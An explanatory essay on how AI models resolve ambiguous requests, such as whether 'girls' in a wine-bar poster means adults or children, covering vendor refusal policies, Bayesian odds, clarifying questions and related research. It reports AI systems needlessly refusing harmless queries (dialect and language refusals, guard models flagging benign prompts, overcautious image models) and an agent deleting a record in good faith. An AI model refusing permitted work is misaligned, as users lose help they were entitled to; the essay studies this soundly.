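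xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from the month before the events on X, lists CSAM among the subjects of the company's input filters. It reports how often the filters missed requests about biology (3%) and chemistry (0%), but gives no figure for CSAM. The card also words the refusal standard slightly differently, as "clear intent to violate the law", and adds that the model should not over-refuse sensitive or controversial queries. xAI used the same standard in April 2026. By then it was also training the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, so deleting a sentence from the system prompt might not undo what the model had learned.

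xAI's tests have improved, but they still leave out the bar owner. For Grok 4, the company used thousands of harmful queries that all demonstrated clear intent, and the model answered almost none of them. Since the policy is to refuse when intent is clear, this test covered only the cases where the policy gives a definite answer. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the queries range from overt to well-hidden intent. The model complied with 0.93% of the general set and with none of the child-safety set. Zero is a good result, though how good depends on the number of tests.

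Those refusal tests contain only queries that the model should refuse, so they do not cover harmless requests that lead to prohibited output. The results also do not show the apparent ages of people in images from xAI's image tool, because Grok 4.6 produces only text.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic also tell their models to give users the benefit of the doubt, OpenAI in its *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic in the constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* several times in 2025, and Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. The table compares both documents with xAI's prompt for Grok 4.

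| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Assume good intent, and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence | Assume best intentions | Do not assume bad intent on thin evidence |
| People who might misuse the answer | Answer unless the query shows clear intent | Accept some risk of misuse when intent is unclear and the information is easy to find | Consider everyone who might plausibly send the message |
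| Sexual content involving minors | Refuse queries that clearly intend to create or distribute it | Never produce it, even in fiction | Never generate CSAM, whatever the instructions |

OpenAI gives the example of a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods. The model should help, even though a thief could pretend to own a shop. In such a case, OpenAI wants the model to risk trusting a dishonest user rather than wrongly suspect an honest one. This argument works because the possible harm is small and a refusal would prevent little of it, since a determined thief could find the information elsewhere. It does not carry over to sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI prohibits in every context, even when the user supplies the material and asks only for a change to it.

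Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response policy for the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer. Claude should therefore weigh how many people would misuse a response, how much harm they could do, and how much everyone else would lose from a refusal, and it does not have to classify a doubtful request as innocent or malicious.

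Anthropic wrote this exercise with misuse in mind, but it can also cover accidents. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, all of them are honest, and 2% receive a prohibited picture. Checking only for bad intent would miss those 20 pictures. A developer who considers the results for the whole group would have to count them, and might change how the model draws people instead of refusing all 1,000 requests.

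The ban on CSAM is one of Anthropic's "hard constraints", which no instruction or argument can override. Anthropic intends these constraints for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, and leaves less certain cases to Claude's broader judgment. This limit is sensible, because otherwise the slightest doubt about a character's age would force a refusal. But the rule alone will often not settle how Claude should treat an ambiguous word like "girl". OpenAI's ban raises a similar difficulty, because the model must still decide whether the person it is describing or drawing is a minor.

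## Working out which meaning and which purpose the user had

A model asked for a "girls' night" poster must work out who "girls" refers to and why the user wants the poster. Researchers and developers call both of these "intent", which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Meaning and purpose

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) discusses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". A listener who knows English but not the circumstances can tell that some male either has a bad habit he can't break or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, the listener must also find out who "he" is, when the speaker said it and which kind of vice the speaker meant. Even then, the listener may not know whether the speaker is calling for help or passing on gossip.

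Purpose can also vary while the meaning stays the same. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each of its test questions with a benign scenario and a malicious one. One question is how to make fire without matches, and a camper and an arsonist would mean the same thing by it. For *DRInQ* (2026), people received a question and an intent and wrote a context that made the intent obvious. An angry parent who says "Have you done your homework?" is scolding, while a classmate might only want to compare answers.

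Most clues that a model might have are informative about one unknown and nearly useless for the other.

| Clue | What "girls" refers to | Why the user wants the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a wine bar | Strong evidence for adults | Almost no evidence |
| The prompt mentions an under-12 team | Children | Little evidence, since anyone can type it |
| The account has a history of fraud | Almost no evidence | Some evidence of bad intent |
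| The user has reworded a refused request five times | Little evidence | Some evidence, though frustrated honest users do this too |

A user's possible purposes are also harder to list than the meanings of a word like "girl", which can be found in a dictionary. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, one participant imagined a person seeking methamphetamine because a landlord would accept it instead of rent. In a clinical encounter, she would ask what the person was looking for, but she doubted that a language model could sort through all the possible reasons.

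In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a grader classified the user's intent from the prompt alone. The researchers report that it erred toward finding malicious intent, including in some prompts that were arguably dual-use. Such errors do limited damage when the labels only sort test results, but a product that refused requests based on them would turn away honest users.

### Saying enough to be understood

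People usually resolve ambiguity without noticing it. Grice explained this by treating conversation as a cooperative activity, in which listeners expect speakers to give as much information as needed and no more, stay relevant, and avoid ambiguity. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

The bar owner leaves out the women's ages because they seem obvious. A customer who wanted children in a wine bar poster would expect the request to surprise the designer, and so would mention their age. A cooperative listener can therefore treat the owner's silence about age as evidence that the owner wants adults.

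Listeners also infer what a speaker wants done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which is phrased as a question but normally leads the hearer to close the door. This kind of inference identifies only the speaker's immediate aim. Grice noted that two people mending a car share the aim of getting it to run, although each may plan to drive off and leave the other stranded. Similarly, a bar owner and a disguised attacker both want the model to produce a picture, and cooperative reasoning about their words won't reveal what either will do with it. Grice also observed that a speaker who quietly violates one of these expectations is liable to mislead, as a disguised attacker hopes to do.

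A bar owner's one-line prompt gives a model less information than a designer would have. The designer may have visited the bar and can hear the owner's tone of voice. The owner may also misjudge how much information the model has and leave out something that the model needs but a person would not.

In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much a few extra words help models interpret a dialect word. They replaced one word in a prompt with a dialect synonym, such as "kicks" for sneakers, and checked how well the output still matched the original request. The substitution lowered human ratings of OpenAI's gpt-image-1 by 22% in prompts of about six words or fewer, but by only 9% in prompts of about nine words or more. All the image and video models they tested did worse with the short prompts.

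### The odds for the wine bar

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form, with *A* for adults, *C* for children and *w* for the words "wine bar", it is

$$\frac{P(A \mid w)}{P(C \mid w)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid C)}$$

*P(A)/P(C)* is the prior odds, which apply before anyone considers the words "wine bar". Corpus frequencies could supply a rough starting figure. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for a picture of a girls' night, 60 mean adults and 40 mean children. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose it is 50, so that people who mean adults are 50 times as likely to mention a wine bar as people who mean children. Then

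$$\frac{60}{40} \times 50 = 75$$

If, for illustration, the odds are 75 to 1 that the user means adults, the chance that this reading is wrong is 1 in 76, or about 1.3%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100,000 people who ask for a girls' night, 60,000 mean adults and 40,000 mean children. If one in 100 of those who mean adults mentions a wine bar, and one in 5,000 of those who mean children does, that is 600 people and 8 people, a ratio of 75 to 1.

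The chance of error depends more on the strength of the clue than on the prior odds. Reversing the prior odds to 40 to 60 would raise the chance of error only to 2.9%, while lowering the clue's likelihood ratio from 50 to 5 would raise it to 12%.

If the prompt also mentions cocktails, this second clue adds much less than its own likelihood ratio of 20 suggests, because wine bars and cocktails tend to be mentioned together. Multiplying by 20 to get odds of 1,500 to 1 would be right only if, among people with the same meaning in mind, those who mention a wine bar were no more likely than the others to mention cocktails.

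The same rule shows why "wine bar" is weak evidence of the user's purpose. An attacker who wants to pass for an honest customer will copy what honest customers write, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1. If 99 in 100 users are honest, then about 99 in 100 of those who write "wine bar" are honest too.

A model also has to use these odds well. If it always assumes the user means adults, it will misread 1.3% of these requests. If it picks a reading at random in proportion to the odds, it will misread 2.6% of them, because it will sometimes draw children for people who meant adults.

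### One reply for everyone who sends the same words

When all of the 76 people send the same words, a model can't tell which of them it is answering. Whatever rule it follows for that message applies to everyone who sends it, including the one person who means something unusual. It is therefore sensible to judge a rule by its total effect on the group, multiplying the frequency of each kind of case by its severity and adding up the results. Anthropic's instruction to imagine everyone who might send a message is a version of this approach.

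Suppose that users ask a chatbot how much wine to buy for a girls' night, and that the odds are again 75 to 1 that they mean adults. The developer forbids helping to serve alcohol to children. Let each needless refusal cost 1 unit of harm, and each answer that puts wine in front of children cost *S* units. For every 76 people, answering everyone costs *S* and refusing everyone costs 75. Answering is better as long as

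$$S < 75$$

The odds also determine how bad a mistake can be before refusing becomes the better choice. If serving wine to children is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should answer. If another kind of mistake had the same 1.3% chance of happening but were 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, answering everyone would do about 13 times as much harm as refusing everyone, so the model should refuse.

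One objection is that this treats an honest person according to what strangers might mean. The model can't avoid this when the messages are identical, but users can by adding information. People who write "for my 40th birthday" are much more likely to have a harmless meaning in mind. A more serious difficulty is that there is no agreed scale for comparing a refusal with harm to a child. The calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but it can't supply the value of *S*.

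Good intent helps with some of this harm and not the rest. The expected harm from a reply can be written as

$$qm + ro$$

where *q* is the share of users who would misuse it, *m* is the harm from misuse, *r* is the share of replies that contain forbidden content, and *o* is the harm done by that content itself. Evidence that users are honest lowers *q*. For instructions on making a campfire, this removes nearly all the harm. For a sexual image of a child, even proof that every user was honest would leave *ro* in place.

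Honest requests can also cause harm at work. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on ordinary workplace tasks, some of which conflict with a safety boundary. For example, an employee may describe two documents as duplicates when they contain different resolutions. An agent that deleted one would destroy a record, even though the employee was acting in good faith.

### Whether language models notice ambiguity

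A model can weigh two readings only if it recognizes that there are two. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this called AmbiEnt. For each of its 1,645 pairs of sentences, the question is whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. The answer can depend on an ambiguity. For example, "John and Anna are married" may mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. Trained linguistics students labeled most of the examples and wrote a clear version of each reading.

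The researchers also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write the readings itself. Human judges accepted 32% of its attempts, compared with about 90% of the dataset's own readings. They judged only 50 examples, so GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the gap is far larger. On true-or-false statements about what a sentence could mean, GPT-4 scored 63%, where guessing would give 50%. It gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings, marking it as true that the sentence could mean either one, that it could mean only the first, and that it could mean only the second.

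A model may do well on familiar examples without having a general skill. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found signs that language models rely partly on memory to resolve ambiguity. Textbook sentences about bats and banks appear many times in training data, but a bar owner's prompt may be new.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models notice an ambiguity and whether they act on it. They gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. They were worse at recognizing clear questions, so part of that success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification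 most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Answering straight away may be reasonable when one reading is much more likely than the others. But the ambiguous questions in this sample averaged 4.3 readings each, and a single unexplained guess would often miss the one the user had in mind. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards confident answers more than admissions of doubt.

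When the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked even fewer clarifying questions, and they generally became no better at spotting ambiguous questions. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable without settling what they meant. Similarly, a long description of a bar's furniture might make a prompt look complete without giving anyone's age.

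### Training models to infer intent

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model to list the possible readings of a request and answer each one. They use "intent" to refer to the request's meaning. In one example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

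The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward for ambiguous requests was recall, which encouraged the model to find more of the valid answers. For clear requests, it was precision, which discouraged the model from inventing interpretations. The training data needed only the valid answers, so nobody had to write out the interpretations.

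The trained model found every valid answer for 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests. The same model without this training did so for 3.8% when instructed to look for several readings, and a model nearly 60 times its size did so for 18.3%. On database questions it had not trained on, the trained model found every answer 49.1% of the time. Versions of the untrained models built to reason at length did no better on the database requests, so longer reasoning alone was not enough.

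The trained model also added alternative readings to questions that had only one. This is largely why only 40.7% of the answers it gave to clear questions about a passage of text were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable for database queries, because the user can ignore the extra ones. It is less reasonable for an image model, because drawing every reading of "girls" in a wine bar would include drawing children with wine. An image model should list the readings in words before it draws anything.

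In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) focused instead on the user's purpose. They trained a guard model, which checks requests before the main model answers, on about 163,000 queries. The guard model first reasons about harmless and harmful explanations for a query, then assigns one of four labels, from completely unharmful to completely harmful. It can also rewrite a borderline query to remove the dangerous part. Across six benchmarks, the largest version let through 1.2% of harmful queries and refused almost no harmless ones, while several earlier guard models wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless queries.

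The comparison favors the new guard. Shen and colleagues counted an error on a harmless query only if their guard refused it outright, but counted any wrong "unsafe" label against the older guards. If the new guard treated a harmless query as borderline and rewrote it, they did not count an error, even if the user then got something different from what they had asked for. Four of the six benchmarks also came from the same collections as the training data. The low error rate may therefore not carry over to ordinary requests.

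Models form some estimate of purpose even without a separate guard. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks whether the user seems benign or adversarial. The pattern predicted refusals, and altering it changed the refusal rate even though the request stayed the same. Altering the pattern for the user's gender had no more effect than a random change. Some refusals remained, so the model was also responding to the content of the request.

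Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's safety reasoning before an answer is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision it would have made anyway. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored a harmful line of thought. When it did, the final answer also tended to become less safe.

To fix this, Kim and Kumar rewarded the model's reasoning and its answer separately. On harmful prompts, the model earned one reward, up to a limit, for examining the dangerous interpretation in its reasoning, and another for giving a safe answer. They report that the resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. They attribute this to the model resolving ambiguity better, but the 1,000 prompts they used to diagnose the problem were plainly harmful, so this explanation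 is less well supported than the result.

The training methods of Shen and colleagues and of Kim and Kumar would not help the bar owner much, because they address the user's purpose and not the women's ages.

### Dialect speakers and second-language users

Prior odds describe an average user, but some groups use words differently. Suppose 90% of Russian speakers who type "girl" in English mean a young woman, because they are thinking of *devushka*, while the model uses the 60 to 40 split. If a café setting has a likelihood ratio of 2, the correct odds in favor of an adult are 18 to 1 for this group, but the model's odds are 3 to 1. That gives a 25% chance that the user means a child, when the true figure is about 5%. These numbers are also invented, but the same kind of error affects any group whose usage differs from the training data.

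Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence of such misreadings. They worked with dialect speakers to assemble 4,200 prompts in six varieties of English, and dialect speakers checked that the prompts were not ambiguous to them. In short prompts, a single British word lowered an automatic score of gpt-image-1's pictures by 5%, while a single African American, Chicano or Indian English word lowered it by about 26%. When a dialect word had another sense in standard American English, models tended to draw the American sense even when the context made it unlikely. For example, "whip" means a car in African American English, but an older model failed to draw a car when prompted for a man driving his whip.

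Refusals also vary with dialect and language, though not always in the same direction. In *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, one system refused 6 of 50 harmless questions in the dialect, including one about the meaning of the everyday word *khosh*, and none in standard Arabic. The other 26 systems refused nothing. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a model that refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, probably because it was reacting to particular English words rather than to what the prompts meant.

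Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models are affected by what users say about themselves and by how they write. They collected over 24,000 responses from two open models that had to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, but their responses were less sanitized, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guidelines, so native speakers' own prompts might have different effects.

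There is less evidence about second-language users. Haq and Saldías summarize an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which three models gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as having weak English. A biography that states the user's proficiency is different from a prompt written by a learner. No published study appears to have measured whether dialect speakers or second-language users receive prohibited content from harmless requests more often than other people.

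A service could try to correct its prior odds by guessing a user's background, but the findings of Haq and Saldías are a reason for caution, because information about identity can itself change how a model treats someone. Users can also feel accused when a model misjudges their purpose. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* called it "insulting" that the system deflected her legitimate question, and blamed Western assumptions built into it. For users who write in their own language, translating words such as *devushka* better would be safer, because it doesn't require guessing who the user is.

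## When to ask the user a clarifying question

When a model cannot tell what a user meant, it can ask a clarifying question instead of answering or refusing. Each question takes the user only a few seconds to answer, but a service that asked about every unclear word would be very annoying. The usual rule is to ask when the expected loss the question would prevent outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

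### What a question is worth

As in the wine-bar estimate, 1 in 76 people (1.3%) who ask a chatbot how much wine to buy for a girls' night means children by "girls". The developer forbids helping to serve alcohol to children. For illustration, a prohibited output counts as 1,000 units of harm, a needless refusal as 10 and a clarifying question as 1.

| Reply | Cost if the user means adults (75 in 76) | Cost if the user means children (1 in 76) | Expected cost |
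|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1,000 | about 13 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | about 10 |
| Ask, then answer or refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Refusing is slightly better than answering at these costs, and asking is far better than either.

If *p* is the chance that the user means children, the expected harm is 1,000*p* from answering, 10(1 − *p*) from refusing and 1 from asking. When *p* is below 0.1%, answering does less expected harm than asking, because more than 1,000 people would have to answer a question to prevent one prohibited output. When *p* is above 90%, refusing does less expected harm than asking, because nearly everyone who answered the question would get a refusal anyway.

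Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of the rule. The value of a question *q* is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{after}}(q) - V_{\text{now}}$$

where *V*<sub>now</sub> is the expected value of the best reply available without asking, and *V*<sub>after</sub> is the expected value of the best reply once the user has answered. The model should ask if the difference exceeds the cost of the question. In the example, the best reply without asking is a refusal, worth about −10, and the best reply after an answer is worth 0. The question is therefore worth about 10 and costs 1.

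The calculation assumes that users answer truthfully, that the model uses the answer correctly, that a question bothers everyone equally, and that the 1.3% is right. Small errors in these numbers would not matter much, because asking would still be the best choice even if the question bothered users nine times as much.

The harm from the bar owner's poster depends on the ages of the people the model draws, regardless of what the owner intended. The calculation gives the same result if the model would draw children in 1 of 76 posters. A developer could instead have the model draw only adults in bars, which might make the clarifying question unnecessary.

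### Why uncertainty is not enough

Some systems ask a clarifying question whenever they are unsure what the user meant. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) describes an early one. A language model writes a clarifying question, simulates ten users' answers to it, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the answers fall into several groups, the request is probably ambiguous. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated answers referred to the back of a car and 40% to a storage chest.

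The experiments covered question answering, translation and logical inference, using models that are now obsolete. When the system could ask about only 10% of requests, it gained between 6% and 24% of the improvement that asking about all of them would have brought, depending on the task and model. Choosing requests at random would bring 10% of that improvement. The paper's summary describes the method as doubling the gain from random choice, which fits the best result but not the typical one.

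This method would usually miss the problem with the girls' night request. If each simulated answer had a 1 in 76 chance of mentioning children, all ten would be about adults 88% of the time, and the request would seem clear. The rare meaning matters because it is so harmful, and a measure of uncertainty doesn't account for harm.

Dong and colleagues tested whether it helps to consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask another question. In one task, a model had to identify an animal from a set of 100, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In another, it had to identify one of 15 diseases based on a real patient's chat with a doctor, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both tasks. Under the value-of-information rule, the model kept asking questions in the diagnosis task for several rounds after a rule based on confidence would have stopped. Across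 these and other tasks, including choosing flights and shopping, they report that their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The value-of-information rule did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. At the largest penalty in one test, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked anything scored 0, so the rule was still asking too many questions. The rule can only be as good as the model's probability estimates, which were less reliable for diseases than for animals. A model that put the chance that children were involved at 0.05% instead of 1.3% would answer the wine question without asking for clarification.

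*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone who has not mentioned avoiding dairy. Given examples of other users' preferences, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users in these tests were language models, which do not lose patience or leave the conversation as people might.

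In a separate question-answering test, the system asked clarifying questions less often when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. That makes sense for most mistakes, since someone who gets a square table instead of a round one can just say so. With prohibited content, the correction comes too late, because the model has already produced the picture of teenagers drinking by the time the bar owner can throw it away.

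Models do not seem to learn when to ask on their own. Su and Cardie found that ten models almost never asked, even about questions they could recognize as ambiguous. On the benchmark described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten models asked too rarely, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. More thinking may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when set to reason harder, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing a better answer.

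One remedy is to train the decision to ask or answer separately from the language model. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) adds a small component that makes this choice and leaves the model itself unchanged. It is meant for cases such as a remark about "the jacket" when several jackets are in view.

Developers can also put a rule about ambiguous requests in the system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists several versions. The vaguest tells the model to be careful with unclear requests. A more explicit one tells it to ask only if the ambiguity affects whether it should answer, refuse or redirect the user. The explicit version is closer to the calculation above. Under it, the model doesn't need to ask about the girl's age when a user requests a picture of a girl on a swing.

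### Asking before drawing

In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tried clarifying questions with early image generators. They collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts, such as "An elephant and a bird flying", in which the elephant may or may not be flying. A language model wrote a question about each prompt. If the question was useful, a person who had been assigned one of the meanings answered it, and the researchers added the answer to the prompt.

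Workers then judged a sample of 400 images. Overall, the clarified prompts produced more pictures with the intended meaning, but they produced fewer for some kinds of sentence, including ones like "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate", where the plate may be in her hand or on the shelf. Knowing what the user means is therefore not enough if the image model can't draw it reliably. The collection also had 355 prompts that left out personal details such as gender, skin color and age. The study treated age only as young or old, so it did not test the difference between a child and an adult.

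In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built systems that could ask up to 15 questions before generating an image. For a picture of breakfast, the system estimates how likely each cuisine is and how much the cuisine matters compared with details such as the type of wood in the table. A simulated user that had been given a target picture answered the questions. Human raters preferred each system's images to a plain image model's in more than 80% of about 550 comparisons.

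Part of that advantage comes from the study's design, because the answers contained details of the target picture that the plain model never received. Some of the scores also kept improving until about the tenth question, and a bar owner who wants a poster wouldn't answer nearly that many. When Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought that clarifying questions could help them or were likely to. The participants were judging a proposed feature, so we can't tell from the survey how they would feel after a month of using it.

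Training can reduce the number of questions an assistant asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on short requests, which a language model wrote from detailed image descriptions after some of the details were removed. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and training rewarded it for recovering the missing details. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant had to learn to ask the most useful questions early.

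Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. People matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is stronger evidence than a test with simulated users. But their scores count every missing detail equally, so an assistant that asks about the lighting but doesn't ask about the women's ages scores as well as one that asks about their ages but not the lighting. A version designed for safety would have to give age much more weight whenever the scene includes alcohol.

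Users can also answer by choosing a picture. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), someone who wants an icon for a hiking club might choose between images of mountains, boots and backpacks. In a study with 128 participants, people rated the final images as 19.8% closer to what they wanted than images made from prompts they wrote themselves, and reported no extra workload. Pictures are risky in the wine bar example, because a service that offered "teenagers" as an option might have to draw teenagers with wine. It could show the faces without drinks, or offer the choices in words.

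### Holding back when a photograph is unclear

Ambiguity can also come from a picture the user supplies. Someone might upload a photograph of unlabeled capsules, which could be vitamins or illegal drugs, and ask how to store them long term. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, trained models to recognize such cases and hold back from answering.

An image counts as ambiguous here when it has at least two plausible interpretations that call for different responses, one of them is unsafe, and nothing visible shows which is correct. The ambiguity has to be in the image itself, so a clear photograph of a lock would not qualify just because the user might be a burglar.

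The researchers found no large collection of ambiguous images, so they made one. They wrote templates for ten kinds of ambiguity, such as unidentified substances, medical scans, and violence that could be sport or acting. Varying the setting, lighting and camera angle gave at least 1,000 possible descriptions for each kind. They alternated between three image generators so that a model could not learn to spot ambiguity from one generator's style. They then used language models to write a question for each image that assumed good intent but would be dangerous to answer confidently if the unsafe interpretation were true. They removed the word "safely" from these questions because it could have hinted at the danger.

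Each training example contained a description of an image, a judgment about whether the description was enough to act on, and a reply. Of the 3,000 examples, half were correct throughout. A quarter described the image wrongly but reasoned sensibly from that description. The last quarter described the image correctly but drew an overconfident conclusion, for instance by declaring a scene safe after noting that an object was hidden.

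A small model learned from these examples to grade each step. The researchers then used its grades as rewards to train a larger model, Qwen 3.5 2B. For each prompt, Qwen wrote four responses and learned to favor those with higher grades. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen with a grader that had seen the same examples but scored only the final reply. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from a different developer.

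| Model | Training | Clear images: correct responses | Ambiguous images: declined because the image was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen | Final reply graded | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen | Every step graded | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma | None | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma | Final reply graded | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma | Every step graded | 63.2% | 63.6% |

The test used 1,200 questions about clear images and 931 about ambiguous images from a separate benchmark. It counted both confident answers and confident refusals as mistakes on the ambiguous cases. Penalizing refusals is useful because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

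Qwen's gain of 13 percentage points on ambiguous images is too large to be a sampling accident. Gemma's gain of 4.6 points barely exceeds the margin of error for samples of this size, which is about 4.4 points. The researchers also did not average over repeated training runs, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

A second analysis tested for excessive caution. When every step was graded, Qwen held back in 91.1% of ambiguous cases, up from 21.8%, and in 4.8% of clear, safe cases, up from 0.3%. Grading only the final reply did worse on both measures, at 72.5% and 11.7%. When every step was graded, Gemma held back in 38.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 12.1%, and in 1.8% of clear, safe cases, up from 0.2%.

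The two analyses scored the same models very differently. Untrained Gemma held back on 59% of ambiguous images in one and 12% in the other, because the judge, GPT-5.4, had different instructions in each. No humans checked its judgments. The percentages themselves therefore mean little, but the models trained on every step did best on ambiguous images in both analyses.

If ambiguous images are rare, even a low rate of needless caution can outweigh the benefit of being cautious. If 20 of every 1,000 photographs were ambiguous and the rest were clear and safe, Qwen would hold back correctly on about 18 and needlessly on about 47.

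Reddy and colleagues train models to decline and explain what they can't see, rather than to ask about it. It would take only a small change for a model that says "I can't tell what these capsules are" to ask "What are these capsules?" instead. Needless caution would then inconvenience users less, since someone with a bottle of vitamins could answer at once.

### Wording the question

Users and mental health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted chatbots to ask before refusing. One user said, "Ask what somebody means." A question can annoy people if it sounds like an accusation or takes longer to answer than the original request took to write.

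A good clarifying question asks for the missing detail. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) instructs a model to write exactly one short question about the single fact that would determine the answer. For the poster, that fact is how old the people in the picture should look, so the model could ask, "About how old should everyone look?" The model can then add the user's answer to the prompt, such as "forties" from the bar owner or "eleven" from the football coach, or refuse if the picture would show children with wine.

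Other questions are worse in ways that are easy to miss. Asking "Can you confirm that this isn't underage drinking?" treats an honest customer as a suspect. "Are they adults?" is polite, but it reveals which answer will get the picture, and a customer could truthfully say "yes" about women of 19, who are too young for the advertising rule.

Hahn and colleagues recommend questions that are relevant, reduce uncertainty, avoid repeating what the user has already said and are easy to answer. These aims can conflict. Their system that offered multiple-choice answers was the easiest to use, while the one that asked open questions gathered more information but sometimes asked about several things at once. Raters found faults in up to 14% of the questions. For example, one system asked whether the picture should include a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one.

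A model may also notice that something is unclear but ask about the wrong detail. Su and Cardie found that models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to missing scope much less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" lacks scope, because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. For the poster, a developer could avoid this mistake by specifying in advance that age is the detail to ask about whenever a scene includes alcohol.

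### False answers, single prompts and tired users

A user can lie in answer to a clarifying question. In a request for a picture, lying about age may achieve little, because someone who says "forties" should get women in their forties. A lie is more useful to someone who wants advice. If a person buying wine for children claims that the guests are adults, the chatbot will help. With the numbers used above, asking would still be the best choice unless more than about two-thirds of the people who meant children lied.

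Questions about purpose are much less useful. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no informational value if the answer can't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the quality of its options. An attacker and a bar owner would both give a respectable answer to "Why do you want this?", so the model would learn almost nothing.

Many image services return a picture from a single prompt, without a conversation. They could put an optional age menu beside the prompt box, so that users can specify an age without the delay of a question. In another method, used by Mehrabi and colleagues, a language model lists the possible scenes in words and the user chooses one. Neither method works when another program sends the prompt and no user is there to choose. The service then has to choose an age itself or refuse.

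Users also tire of questions. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to each one, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since a fifth question is probably more irritating than the first. A service can limit the irritation by remembering an answer for the rest of the conversation and by asking only when a wrong guess could produce something prohibited. It should also let people skip the question, although the request then remains ambiguous.

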